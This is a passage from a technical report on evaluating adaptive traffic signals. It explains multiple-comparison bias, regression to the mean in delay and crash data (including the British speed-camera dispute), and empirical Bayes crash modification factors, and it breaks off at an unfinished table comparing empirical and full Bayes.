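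The same problem affects stops. A drop from 1 stop to 0.5 and a drop from 14 stops to 7 on a ten-mile road are both 50 percent reductions, but the first saves half a stop per trip and the second saves seven. Percentages are also asymmetric, as FHWA points out, because a rise from 0.5 stops back to 1 is a 100 percent increase. A report should give the original values, the number of people affected and the change in seconds or stops alongside any percentage.

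### Setting the objective before the test

Different objectives need different measures. For a green wave, the obvious measures are stops and arrivals on green. To judge fair access, an evaluator needs the delay or the use of green on every movement. To judge reliability, she needs enough trips to estimate how long the slow ones take. *Field Evaluations of an Adaptive Traffic Signal* (2015) used six months of commercial travel-time data to measure reliability on six corridors in Virginia. Those data give a much better estimate of the 95th-percentile travel time than a few drives would, but the study measured delay only on the main roads.

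Few agencies set targets in advance. FHWA found one that did, Menlo Park in California, which aimed for 7 percent fewer stops and 5 percent improvements in travel time, speed and side-street delay, with lower targets for the evening peak. The system met the off-peak targets and largely met the evening ones. Because the targets included side-street delay, the system could not meet them all simply by taking green time from the side streets.

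FHWA argues that an evaluation should test whether the signals meet the agency's objectives, rather than how much they improve on the old timings in percentage terms. On Power Road, this approach gave a clearer answer than the averages did. It showed that both modes provided fair access but no green wave, since test cars stopped at least twice per mile. A percentage comparison alone would have missed this shared failure. An evaluation still needs a baseline, because if a road meets its target under both systems, the new one may have added nothing. FHWA also concedes that most of these measures have no accepted thresholds.

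### Picking the best of many measures

An evaluator who collects many measures and picks the headline afterwards will often find an improvement even if the system has no effect. If she tests 20 independent measures at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. About half of these false positives would show the system doing worse, but the chance of at least one false improvement is still about 40 percent (1 − 0.975²⁰).

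Real measures overlap (speed, for example, is distance divided by travel time), so the exact figure differs. But the test-car results from Power Road alone offer 48 comparisons, covering travel time, speed and stops on eight routes, and the buffer index in three periods on each. The buffer index for northbound evening trips fell by 70 percent while stops on the same route rose by 25 percent, so a press release and a critic could give opposite accounts using only true figures.

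Choosing the best place or hour has the same effect. OTREC, a transport research consortium in Oregon, reports that the gains from SCATS in Portland varied with the time of day and direction of travel. The 51 percent saving from the Phoenix area is the highest weekday figure from a pilot in four project areas, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Application of Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Arizona* (2021). If four areas had no true gain and each result had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the four results would show a saving of about 10 percent on average. Errors of that size couldn't produce a 51 percent saving, but they could have inflated the figure.

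One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each measure. With 20 measures, the Bonferroni correction tests each at the 0.25 percent level (5 percent divided by 20), which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, even if the measures are correlated. The stricter threshold requires more data, so a switchback that needed about 16 days per arm for a single measure would need about 30 to keep the same power.

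It is usually easier to name one primary measure before the test, such as total person-delay, and treat the others as supporting evidence. The evaluator should also name the losses that would count as failure. For example, she could decide that side-street delay must not rise by more than 5 seconds. Requiring only "no significant increase" is too weak, because a study with very little side-street data will rarely find one even if delay rises. If the estimate is a 3-second rise with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to +10, the system hasn't yet passed, because the interval includes rises of more than 5 seconds. Crashes also belong on the list, although they are too rare to assess in a few weeks.

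### What the controller optimises

An adaptive system can do what its designers intended and still not give the city what it wants. In Mesa on Saturdays, SCATS lengthened the cycle and took a little green time from the coordinated phases to bring green occupancy closer to the target. FHWA notes that SCATS is designed to do this. The change helped with fair access but not with the green wave the city also wanted.

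A learned controller optimises whatever its reward measures. If the reward counts only waiting cars, training does not discourage long waits for pedestrians, and the controller may treat a bus like any other vehicle. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues therefore scores controllers on an objective that includes safety conflicts and fairness as well as queues and delay.

Using the controller's own reward as the main measure tests only whether the optimisation worked. It also relies on the controller's detectors and queue-estimation method, so a fault in either could affect both the control and the score. FHWA excluded measures specific to particular adaptive systems from its list of candidates, to keep the evaluation generic and transparent. An independent measurement of delay on all approaches, including delay to pedestrians and bus passengers, would also reveal losses that the reward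 omits.

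## Regression to the mean

A city that measures delay on every approach can still report a false gain if it puts the new system wherever the measured delay was worst. At some of those junctions, delay was unusually high when it was measured. Because of regression to the mean, it will probably be lower next time, whatever controls the signals.

The name comes from Francis Galton, who compared the heights of parents and their adult children in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). In *Natural Inheritance*, he put average height at 68¼ inches and reported that sons differ from it, on average, by a third as much as their parent does. So the sons of men six inches above average height were about two inches above it.

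The pattern also holds in reverse, since exceptionally tall sons have fathers who are, on average, closer to ordinary height. The spread of heights can stay the same from one generation to the next because other families produce the new extremes. Likewise, when this month's worst junctions improve, others will perform unusually badly.

### A false gain of 12 percent

Suppose the average delay across a city's junctions is 40 seconds. Usual delays vary between junctions with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and each junction's delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 seconds. The city measures every junction for one day and picks one with a delay of 60 seconds.

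That junction's usual delay is probably well below 60 seconds. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, junctions with a usual delay of about 52 seconds are seven times as common as those at about 60. A 52-second junction has a reading of 60 only on a bad day, and such days are about 0.4 times as common as typical ones. So about three times as many 60-second readings come from 52-second junctions on a bad day as from 60-second junctions on a typical day.

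Averaging over all the junctions that could have produced the reading gives a simple formula:

expected next value = group mean + r × (observed value − group mean)

Here r is the share of the observed variance that comes from lasting differences between sites. In the example, r = 8² / (8² + 6²) = 0.64, so the expected next measurement is 40 + 0.64 × 20 = 52.8 seconds. That is an apparent improvement of 12 percent with no change to the signals.

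Measuring for longer reduces the false gain. The average of nine independent days has a noise variance of 36 / 9 = 4, which raises r to 64 / 68 = 0.94. The expected next value is then 58.8 seconds, and the false gain falls to about 2 percent. Nine consecutive days help less because the noise on nearby days is correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent days and halves with each further day of separation, r is only 0.86 and the false gain is nearly 5 percent.

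A city can estimate r from its own records by calculating the correlation between measurements of the same junctions in two periods. The periods need to be equally long and far enough apart not to share temporary conditions, with no change to the signals in between. The formula predicts the average for many such junctions, so any one of them may still get worse.

### Why crash records regress so much

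Road-safety researchers worked out the consequences of regression to the mean early because crashes are rare, so a site's yearly count is very noisy. Hauer pointed out in *Bias-by-selection* (1980) that if an agency selects sites for their poor record, crashes there will fall on average even if the treatment does nothing.

In records covering 20,762 one-kilometre sections of Ontario highway, 791 sections had exactly three accidents in one year. Those sections averaged 1.84 accidents the next year, a drop of 39 percent, while accidents across the network rose slightly. Sections with no accidents in the first year averaged 0.40 in the second.

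Some of the bad sections may have had repairs in the meantime, but chance alone predicts a fall of almost exactly this size. Suppose accidents on each section follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. If m is a section's long-run average and P(k) is its chance of having k accidents in a year, then

m × P(k) = (k + 1) × P(k + 1)

Added up over all sections, the left side is the number of accidents expected next year on sections that had k this year, and the right side is the number expected this year on sections with k + 1. In Ontario, 374 sections had four accidents each, 1,496 in total. The 791 sections with three accidents each should therefore have had about 1,496 the following year, and they had 1,456. Anyone who expected the same 2,373 accidents as the year before could have credited an ineffective treatment with preventing 917.

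Longer records also reduce regression to the mean. On rural roads in Israel, sections chosen for having at least one accident in a single year had 40 percent fewer accidents the next year. When sections were chosen for averaging at least one a year over six years, the drop was 14 percent. Abbess, Jarrett and Wright calculated the effect for two British counties in 1981, and it shrank as the record got longer, according to the *Road Safety Manual* of PIARC, the world road association. The Federal Highway Administration advises agencies to average three to five years of crashes, provided the site hasn't changed.

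The National Academies found the same regression on largely unaltered roads in Utah, and noted that a site with more collisions isn't necessarily a stronger candidate for improvement than one with fewer.

### How much of a reported benefit survives

Agencies usually take a while to treat a site after choosing it, and researchers can use crashes during that wait to estimate regression to the mean. Mountain, Maher and Fawaz did this in a 1998 study, summarised by PIARC, of more than 900 sites and 13,612 crashes. They compared the crash rate during the wait with the rate in the period that led to the site's selection, and treated the difference as regression. The table gives some of their results as percentages of the original crash rate.

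| Treatment | Apparent reduction | Regression to the mean | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface treatment, wet-road crashes | 67 | 40 | 27 |
| Street lighting | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Traffic management | 41 | 19 | 22 |
| Mini-roundabouts | 68 | 3 | 65 |
| All treatments | 43 | 20 | 23 |

Nearly half of the overall reduction had happened before any work began. A general decline in crashes would also show up in the middle column unless the researchers adjusted for it, so regression may account for a little less of the reduction than the table suggests. Street lighting lost most of its apparent benefit and mini-roundabouts lost almost none, so halving every reported gain would often give the wrong answer.

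*Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2012) summarises Rune Elvik's comparison of 36 before-after studies of black spots, places with an unusually high number of crashes. Studies that did not correct for bias reported crash reductions of 50 to 90 percent. The reported reductions were smaller in studies that corrected for more sources of bias. Studies that allowed for trends, regression to the mean and the movement of crashes to nearby roads found no statistically significant effect.

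That result doesn't prove that black-spot treatment is useless, because a real effect can be too small to detect with the available data. The correction for crashes moving elsewhere is also questionable. PIARC cites one study in which crashes around treated sites rose by about 9 percent. But an agency leaves a neighbouring junction untreated partly because its record looks better, and some of that better record is luck. Crashes there will tend to rise even if the treatment next door doesn't affect them. Fawaz and Mountain (1992) describe a controversy over whether this "migration" is real or an illusion caused by selection. If it is partly an illusion, subtracting it makes the treatment look less effective than it was.

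De Pauw and colleagues found that redesigning dangerous intersections in Flanders had a substantial benefit, even after correcting for regression to the mean. The government had selected 809 black spots from crash records for 1997 to 1999. The researchers evaluated 134 intersections that it redesigned between 2004 and 2007. They left the selection years out of the baseline and applied an empirical Bayes correction, which combines a site's own record with the record expected of similar sites. Relative to the comparison groups, injury crashes fell by 24 to 27 percent and crashes with serious or fatal injuries by 40 to 52 percent.

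### The dispute over British speed cameras

Britain expanded its use of speed cameras rapidly between 2001 and 2005. A site needed a minimum number of recent injury collisions to qualify for a camera, and the qualifying years often overlapped with the baseline that evaluators later used. A national evaluation of more than 4,000 sites found that, after allowing for trends and seasons, the number of people killed or seriously injured had fallen by 46.8 percent at fixed urban cameras and 34.9 percent at mobile urban ones.

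Correcting these figures for regression required extra data, and the local camera partnerships supplied usable data for only 216 urban sites. Mountain and Maher analysed those sites for the evaluation. Allsop (2010) compared their results with other evidence in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity. The table gives the estimated percentage reductions in the number of people killed or seriously injured at urban sites. The two rows for the 216 sites give reductions in fatal or serious collisions instead.

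| Estimate | Fixed cameras | Mobile cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All urban sites, uncorrected | 46.8 | 34.9 |
| 216 sites, uncorrected | 38.9 | 51.6 |
| 216 sites, corrected for regression | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| All urban sites, using the correction from the 216 | 29.8 | 9.7 |
| All urban sites, using older records | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Predicted from the change in traffic speed | 41 | 10 |
| Allsop's own judgement | 35 to 40 | 15 to 30 |

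Allsop accepted that regression had inflated the uncorrected figures, but thought Mountain and Maher had probably overcorrected. The 216 sites were not representative, and two-thirds of the fixed cameras among them were in one county, Staffordshire, where the results were unusually poor. He also questioned the mean to which the sites should regress. Mountain and Maher predicted each site's collisions from ordinary roads with the same speed limits, taking account of traffic, length and the number of minor junctions. But police and engineers had picked camera sites for their history of speed-related collisions, so even in a typical year these sites may have been more dangerous than the roads used for the prediction.

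The choice of mean can greatly change the estimated false gain. If the junction measured at 60 seconds belonged to a group of busy junctions with a mean of 50 instead of 40, and r stayed at 0.64, its expected next value would be 56.4 seconds. The false gain would be 6 percent instead of 12. Allsop quotes an analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean.

Mountain and Maher replied that speeding at the camera sites was not unusual for such roads. Allsop doubted that this made the sites typical in other ways, but his own check gave a result close to their correction. He obtained records for the three years before the baseline, which the sites' later selection should have affected less. In the four partnerships with figures for serious casualties or collisions, the total rose from 757 in the earlier period to 910 in the baseline, although the national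 trend would have reduced it to about 681. Taken at face value, this means the baseline was about 34 percent too high. The check is imperfect because one partnership accounted for more than half of the rise, and some roads may really have become more dangerous.

Allsop's final ranges are higher than both corrected estimates for all urban sites. For fixed cameras, he could cite a 16 percent drop in average speed. In earlier research, deaths and serious injuries had varied with roughly the cube of average speed, so this drop implies a 41 percent reduction (0.84³ ≈ 0.59). Speed surveys are much less prone to regression than crash counts because many vehicles pass in a short time. But the cube rule came from other roads, so it can't give an exact figure for these sites. A reduction of between a quarter and two-fifths seems reasonable for fixed urban cameras. The speed evidence gives little support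 to the top of Allsop's range for mobile cameras.

Two London studies that Allsop reviewed were designed to account for regression to the mean. One matched 77 camera sites with untreated sites that had similar collision records, and attributed a 21 percent reduction in fatal or serious collisions to the cameras. The other covered the whole road network in West London, where lucky sites getting worse should balance unlucky sites getting better. After subtracting an apparent increase on smaller roads, it found a reduction equal to about 6 percent of the trunk-road total. The percentages aren't comparable, because the second study spread the cameras' effect over many miles of road without cameras.

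Uncorrected comparisons remained common after this debate. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its annual bulletins on more than 400 camera sites, published since 2010, had not allowed for trend or regression. By contrast, Newcastle University's *The Evaluation of Mobile Road Safety Cameras in North Yorkshire* (2017) estimated the changes due to trend and regression and attributed only the remainder to the cameras. The university's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) evaluated 50 sites in the same area and again found some evidence of regression.

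Another approach divides each site's record into four periods, so that the evaluator can exclude the years that led to the site's selection. Allsop and Dave Finney, a critic of speed cameras, both used versions of it. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that the transport department's head of statistics called the logic straightforward. However, Forster (2014), in *Evaluating road safety schemes*, described two papers that applied the same new evaluation method and reached contradictory conclusions.

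### Acting after a bad month

Regression can also mislead a city that has only one junction to treat, because choosing when to act is a form of selection. Officials tend to call in a vendor after a bad month or a wave of complaints, and if traffic then returns to normal, the new system gets the credit.

The formula works for a single site if the site's long-run average replaces the group mean and the correlation between one month and a later one replaces r. Suppose delay at a junction usually averages 50 seconds but reaches 62 in a bad month, and the correlation between successive months is 0.3. The expected delay next month is 50 + 0.3 × 12 = 53.6 seconds, a false gain of about 14 percent with no change to the signals. As the correlation fades over the following months, the expected delay drifts back towards 50, so the false gain grows.

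*What is regression to the mean?*, an explainer from Utah's transportation department, gives the example of an agency that changes a signal's phases after a serious left-turn crash. No similar crash happens the next year, and the agency concludes that the change worked. The explainer calls this conclusion incorrect, but "unsupported" would be fairer, since the new phases may have helped. If such a crash happens there once every five years on average, the chance of a year without one is 82 percent even without any change to the signal.

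TransportXtra's *In passing* describes a more extreme case from Willmering, a small town in Bavaria that turned to a supposed cure after five fatal accidents in ten months on one stretch of road. Almost any cure would have looked effective after that many accidents. The Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* makes the same point with a site that goes untreated because the money runs out. Crashes there would probably still fall, but nobody would conclude that the lack of treatment had made the road safer.

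An ordinary comparison group doesn't correct for regression to the mean. Nearby roads that had a normal month will show no improvement, so subtracting their change leaves the false gain intact. A better baseline uses only measurements from the weeks after the decision to act, provided the bad spell has passed by then.

### Choosing the best pilot

A city makes the same mistake in reverse when it tries a system in several places and uses the best result to predict what a full rollout will achieve. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* compares this kind of selection to golf. The ten leaders after two rounds of the Open score, on average, about four strokes per round worse in the next two, because their early scores reflected good luck as well as skill.

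Suppose a city tests a controller on ten corridors. The true gains average 5 percent and vary between corridors with a standard deviation of 3 points, while measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the ten measured gains will be about 12.7 percent on average. The share of variance that comes from true differences between corridors, r, is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so a second test on the winning corridor should show a gain of about 7.8 percent. If the ten corridors are typical, the expected gain across the rest of the city is 5 percent.

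A manager who promised 13 percent may then blame poor installation or maintenance for a rollout that matched the pilots' average. Similarly, when a city tests several vendors and buys from the winner, the winner may well be the best choice, but its measured gain will probably be too high. If each pilot also took place at a junction chosen for its bad record, and measured the gain against that record, then choosing the junction and choosing the winner both exaggerate the gain.

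### When regression is too small to matter

Regression to the mean occurs only when a choice depends on a noisy measurement. If a city equips every junction or picks sites at random, there is no reason to expect that those junctions had been performing unusually badly, unless the city acted because the whole network was having a bad spell. The same applies when officials choose sites for reasons unrelated to performance. For example, FHWA and the developers of its early adaptive systems picked pilot cities where they had contacts, so regression probably had little effect on those results. If an agency picks roads that have recently done well, regression makes a new system look worse than it is.

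The bias also disappears if the evaluator chooses the site first and then takes new measurements for both sides of the comparison. A long off-on test at a city's worst junction is therefore not biased by the junction's selection, as long as the temporary trouble has ended before the test begins. A randomised switchback is unbiased even if the trouble continues into the test.

Regression to the mean may account for only a small part of a reported gain, even when someone chose the sites for their bad record and reused that record as the baseline. Measurements over several months can bring r close to 1 for delay, although rarely for crashes. Regression alone would produce a 30 percent gain at the junction that measured 60 seconds only if r were 0.1, meaning that nine-tenths of the variation between junctions was temporary. A critic who blames regression for a gain of that size should have to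 show that the measurements were that noisy.

A city with old data can test for regression to the mean by applying its selection rule to a year before it had the new system and checking how the chosen junctions performed the following year. If the ten worst junctions of 2023 improved by 3 percent in 2024 with no change to their signals, while the rest of the network stayed the same, regression is unlikely to explain most of a 20 percent gain at junctions chosen by the same rule in 2025.

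## Correcting crash counts with the empirical Bayes method

A junction that a city picks for its bad crash record will usually have fewer crashes afterwards, whatever controls its signals. The standard correction in road safety is the empirical Bayes method, which replaces the recorded number of crashes with an estimate of the junction's long-run average. *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), lecture notes from Texas A&M University, traces the method to a 1981 paper by Abbess and colleagues in Britain and credits Hauer with refining it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

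The method combines two kinds of evidence about how dangerous a place is, which *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"* describes as the place's traits, such as its traffic and geometry, and its accident record. A junction with 14 crashes might be dangerous or just unlucky, and its traits help show which is more likely. According to *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, combining the two also gives a more precise estimate than two or three years of crashes alone, which is useful even if nobody chose the site for its record.

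### What similar junctions would have

A safety performance function gives the number of crashes to expect at a junction with certain traits. Researchers fit it to the records of many junctions. Fontaine, Ma and Hu (2015), in *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology Pilot*, used functions that earlier researchers had fitted for Virginia. The one for four-way signalised junctions in the north of the state is

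crashes per year = exp(−7.6234) × (major-road traffic)^0.6742 × (minor-road traffic)^0.3453

The function takes traffic in vehicles per day. With 30,000 on the major road and 5,000 on the minor one, it gives 9.7 crashes a year. Doubling the major-road traffic raises the crash figure by about 60 percent. Fontaine and colleagues then multiplied the function's result by factors for features such as turn lanes and lighting.

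Junctions with the same traffic and layout still differ in ways the function misses, such as a driveway hidden behind a hedge. The dispersion parameter, k, measures how much they differ. If the function predicts μ crashes, the long-run averages of similar junctions have a variance of kμ². For the northern Virginia function, k is about 0.65.

### The corrected estimate

The evaluator first calculates a weight and then a weighted average for each site:

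w = 1 / (1 + kμ)

m = wμ + (1 − w)x

Here μ is the predicted number of crashes for the whole "before" period, x is the number recorded in that period, and m is the corrected estimate. A large k means that similar junctions differ a lot, so the prediction is a poor guide and the site's own record gets more weight. The record also gets more weight as μ grows, because larger counts are relatively less noisy. The formula matches the one for delay in the previous section, with μ as the group mean and 1 − w in place of r.

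Next, the evaluator projects the estimate into the "after" period. The factor c is the function's prediction for that period divided by its prediction for the "before" period, which allows for changes in traffic and for periods of different lengths. Adding up over all sites gives the total number of crashes expected without the new system, E, and its variance, V:

E = Σ cm

V = Σ c²(1 − w)m

If O is the number of crashes that actually happened in the "after" period, the index of effectiveness and its variance are

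θ = (O / E) / (1 + V/E²)

Var(θ) = θ² (1/O + V/E²) / (1 + V/E²)²

The denominator of θ includes a small correction, because dividing by an uncertain number gives a result that is slightly too high on average. Road-safety researchers also call θ a crash modification factor. A value of 0.9 means 10 percent fewer crashes than expected, and a value above 1 means more.

Suppose a city installs a new system at 20 identical junctions. The function predicts 6 crashes at each junction in the "before" period, but each had 14, and k is 0.5. Then w = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the corrected estimate for each junction is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 = 12 crashes. Each junction then has 11 crashes in an equally long "after" period with unchanged traffic.

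A simple comparison of 11 with 14 shows a 21 percent fall with a standard error of about 7 points, which looks clearly significant. With the correction, E is 20 × 12 = 240, V is 20 × 0.75 × 12 = 180, and O is 220. θ is then about 0.91, a fall of 9 percent, with a standard error of 8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.07, so the new system may have had no effect on crashes.

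### Crash studies of adaptive signals

Fontaine and colleagues applied this method to 47 Virginia junctions with InSync, using five years of crashes before installation and one or two years after. A Texas A&M team studied Virginia's InSync corridors again for FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021), along with junctions in Florida and in Tyler, Texas. The team found suitable untreated junctions only in Florida. For Virginia and Texas, it fitted an interrupted time series, which does not use similar sites to correct crash counts.

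*Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kodi, Kitali and colleagues, 2022) used empirical Bayes at another set of Florida junctions, some with InSync and some with SynchroGreen. In Pennsylvania, *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (Khattak, Magalotti and Fontaine, 2018) studied InSync and Surtrac, and *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell, 2020) used data from across the state. *Safety Analysis and Crash Modification Factors of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Osorio and Benekohal, 2019) covered six SynchroGreen junctions in Champaign, Illinois.

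The table gives each study's crash modification factors, with 95 percent intervals in brackets where a study gave an interval or a standard error. Khattak and colleagues' figures come from *Install adaptive traffic signal control*, an entry in the federal CMF Clearinghouse database, and from the literature review in *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, Kitali's 2025 webinar presentation of the study by Kodi and colleagues.

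| Study | Treated junctions | Method | All crashes | Fatal and injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and colleagues, Virginia | 47 | Empirical Bayes | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.93) | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.08) |
| FHWA, Virginia | 68 | Time series | 0.87, significant only at the 10 percent level | 0.64, significant |
| FHWA, Texas | 25 | Time series | 1.00, not significant | 1.11, not significant |
| FHWA, Florida | 45 | Empirical Bayes | 1.05 (0.97 to 1.12) | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.15) |
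| Kodi and colleagues, Florida | 42 | Empirical Bayes | 0.95 (0.94 to 0.96) | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.97) |
| Khattak and colleagues, Pennsylvania | 41 | Empirical Bayes | 0.87 (0.76 to 0.98) | 0.64, significant |
| Tang and colleagues, Pennsylvania | statewide data | Empirical Bayes | 1.08, not significant | 1.00, not significant |
| Osorio and Benekohal, Illinois | 6 | Empirical Bayes | about 1 | 0.67, not significant |

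Every treated junction in Fontaine and colleagues' study and in FHWA's Florida study had InSync, yet the two studies' intervals for all crashes don't overlap. Neither chance nor the choice of product is therefore likely to explain the whole difference.

Two of the best-known Michigan studies didn't use the correction. According to FHWA's literature review, Dutta and colleagues compared nine SCATS junctions with 14 pre-timed ones and found about 17 percent fewer crashes per mile with SCATS, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fink and colleagues compared SCATS junctions in Oakland County with similar junctions elsewhere in the state, 498 in all, and estimated that SCATS reduced angle crashes (those between vehicles on crossing paths) by 19 percent. Their study used no "before" period, so it avoided the usual problem of regression to the mean. But if Oakland County's junctions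 were safer for some reason missing from the model, the estimate wrongly attributes that difference to SCATS.

### Virginia

Fontaine and colleagues found a clear reduction in all crashes but not in fatal and injury crashes, which suggests that most of the benefit was in minor collisions. FHWA found the reverse in its Virginia data, where fatal and injury crashes fell by 36 percent and damage-only crashes rose by 2 percent. The two studies cover the same ten corridors and much the same years. The choice of method, or of junctions along those corridors, therefore made a large difference to the result. (FHWA's concluding chapter also swaps Fontaine and colleagues' two figures, giving 0.83 for fatal and injury crashes.)

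Virginia's transportation department chose its pilot sites for variable traffic, busy side streets, conflicts with pedestrians or buses, and local support. Crash records weren't among the criteria, so regression to the mean was probably a minor problem. A general fall in crashes is a more likely source of bias, because the projection adjusted only for traffic and the length of the periods. In FHWA's later model, crashes on these corridors fall by about 1 percent a year, which could account for about 4 of the 17 points.

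The interval is probably too narrow as well, because the formula treats junctions as independent even though neighbouring junctions share drivers, weather and signal settings. Fontaine and colleagues also gave a ratio for each corridor, ranging from 0.52 to 1.38. The simple average of these ratios is 0.89, and their spread implies a standard error of about 0.10. This estimate doesn't rule out a zero effect (a ratio of 1), although it gives small corridors as much weight as large ones.

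The crash totals are also hard to reconcile with the number of junctions. Fontaine and colleagues list 1,747 crashes in the "before" period and an average of 6.35 per junction per year, which implies 275 junction-years of data. Five years of data from the 47 junctions would give only 235, but their breakdown by traffic volume covers 55 junctions, which would give exactly 275. The average after installation was 5.95, so the uncorrected fall was 6 percent, or 20 percent if the earlier crashes occurred over 235 junction-years. It isn't clear which set of junctions produced the 17 percent.

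### Florida and Pennsylvania

The intervals from Kodi and colleagues are far too narrow. Kitali gives a standard error of 0.003 for all crashes. The treated junctions had roughly 2,600 crashes in the "after" period, and random variation in a count of that size alone produces a standard error of about 0.02. The interval should be at least as wide as 0.91 to 0.99.

Kitali's slides also show that average crashes at the treated junctions fell 39 percent, from 32.7 to 20.1 a year, while crashes at the comparison junctions rose slightly. The method attributes only a 5 percent drop to the signals. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the rest, because with so many crashes the method would rely almost entirely on each site's own record. Differences in how many years each junction had in each period could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

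In Pennsylvania, the early estimates depend heavily on the safety performance functions. For the 32 InSync junctions in Khattak and colleagues' study, CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details* (2018) lists 321 crashes in 128 junction-years before installation and 245 in 96 junction-years after. Crashes per junction therefore didn't fall, with 2.51 a year before and 2.55 after. The estimated crash modification factor is 0.86 because the predicted rate without InSync was about 3.0 a year. That prediction may be correct, since traffic could have grown or the "before" years could have had unusually few crashes by chance, but the whole estimated benefit depends on it. For Surtrac, the CMF Clearinghouse gives a factor of 0.5, based on six junctions with two years of "before" data each.

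Later Pennsylvania studies found no such benefit. Tang and colleagues criticised earlier work for its small samples and weak designs, and their own crash modification factor for all crashes was slightly above 1. They also found that the effect didn't change from year to year, so drivers' unfamiliarity with the new signals probably didn't hide a benefit. Gayah and Donnell (2022), in *Updated CMFs for Adaptive Traffic Signals in Pennsylvania*, estimated the factor at 1.036. The largest study, *Comparison of safety effect estimates from propensity scores-potential outcomes framework* (2024), covered 338 adaptive junctions in the state and also found slightly more crashes than expected, although some of the increases weren't statistically significant.

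The Pennsylvania results and FHWA's Florida result make it unlikely that adaptive signals generally reduce crashes by a large amount. The results are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect, and with different effects on different roads. Fontaine and colleagues, for example, found a factor of 0.72 on roads with more than 30,000 vehicles a day and 0.95 on quieter ones. Kitali's figures also show a larger benefit on busier roads.

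The results by crash type don't settle how adaptive signals affect safety either. Many researchers expected fewer stops to mean fewer rear-end crashes. In Texas, FHWA found 44 percent fewer rear-end crashes than a fitted trend predicted, but that trend rose by about 16 percent a year, and FHWA had only two full years of data from before the installation year. In Virginia, rear-end crashes rose from 51 to 58 percent of all crashes, a change that wasn't significant. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that InSync may offset the benefit of fewer stops by skipping or repeating phases. FHWA's estimates for angle crashes range from a 40 percent fall in Virginia to a 24 percent rise in Florida.

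### When the reference group is wrong

In the example of 20 junctions, the prediction of 6 crashes came from sites assumed to be similar. If the right figure were 10, because the treated junctions have some danger that the function does not account for, w would be 0.17 and the corrected estimate would be 13.3 crashes instead of 12. The estimated fall would then be 18 percent, and the confidence interval would no longer include zero effect. We cannot tell from the crash records of the treated junctions which prediction is right.

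A function based on average daily traffic is especially likely to miss why an agency chose a site for adaptive control. Agencies favour roads with unpredictable traffic, and two roads that average 30,000 vehicles a day can differ greatly in how much their traffic varies. FHWA's team would have needed detailed hourly counts and signal timings to match sites on this variability, but had few such data.

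Its solution in Florida was a reference group of 42 junctions that got adaptive signals in 2017, after the crash data ended. Local agencies had presumably chosen them for much the same reasons as the 45 junctions treated earlier. This is a good way to match sites when nobody recorded why they were chosen, but it could mislead if an agency chose the later sites because of a recent run of crashes, since the reference group's own crash counts would then be too high.

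Using the treated sites' own records to fit the function causes a different problem. *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* points out that the evaluator then uses the same data twice, once for the prediction and once for the record. If the treated sites make up a large part of the sample, their chance high counts also raise the prediction, and the method corrects too little.

### Changes in how police record crashes

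Crash reporting can change between the two periods. A police force may stop attending minor collisions, or a state may raise the damage threshold above which drivers must report one. If the change affects treated and untreated junctions alike, an evaluator can allow for it by giving the safety performance function a separate level for each year. FHWA did this in Florida, where recorded crashes at untreated junctions with the same traffic and layout were 42 percent higher in 2016 than in 2010.

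Without the yearly levels, an evaluator would have expected too few crashes in the later years and might have blamed the new signals for the increase. The yearly levels don't correct for a change in reporting that occurs only in the treated city. Such changes probably affect counts of fatal and injury crashes less than counts of damage-only crashes, so a benefit that appears only in damage-only crashes is a reason to check the reporting rules.

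### Too few crashes

The correction reduces bias but can't make up for having too few crashes to analyze. Even an evaluator who knew the expected number of crashes exactly would need roughly 640 crashes in the "after" period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10 percent reduction. Fontaine and colleagues had 393, including 150 fatal or injury crashes.

Osorio and Benekohal had only six junctions and 18 months of "after" data. Their factor of 0.67 for fatal and injury crashes involving more than one vehicle was significant only at what they call the 87 percent level. If the signals had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. Yet they say it clearly indicates a decreasing trend. The project's final report, *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues, 2019), suggests that slower traffic under the adaptive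 system may have contributed to the decline, but the data don't establish that there was one.

### Full Bayes

The empirical Bayes formulas treat μ and k as known, although researchers estimate both from reference sites. With 42 reference junctions, the uncertainty in these estimates can be large. The full Bayes method includes this uncertainty in the final interval.

Instead of a single best value for each unknown, the analyst specifies a prior distribution, which describes the plausible values before seeing the data. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values that are consistent with both the priors and the crash records. In FHWA's version, each draw gives an average crash frequency for the treated sites before and after installation (T₀ and T₁) and for the comparison sites in the same periods (C₀ and C₁). The index for that draw is

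θ = T₁ / (T₀ × C₁/C₀)

The spread of θ across the draws shows how uncertain the result is. To account for regression to the mean, the method uses estimated long-run frequencies as the averages in this formula instead of raw counts.

FHWA applied both methods to the same 87 Florida junctions:

| Crash type | Empirical Bayes | Full Bayes |
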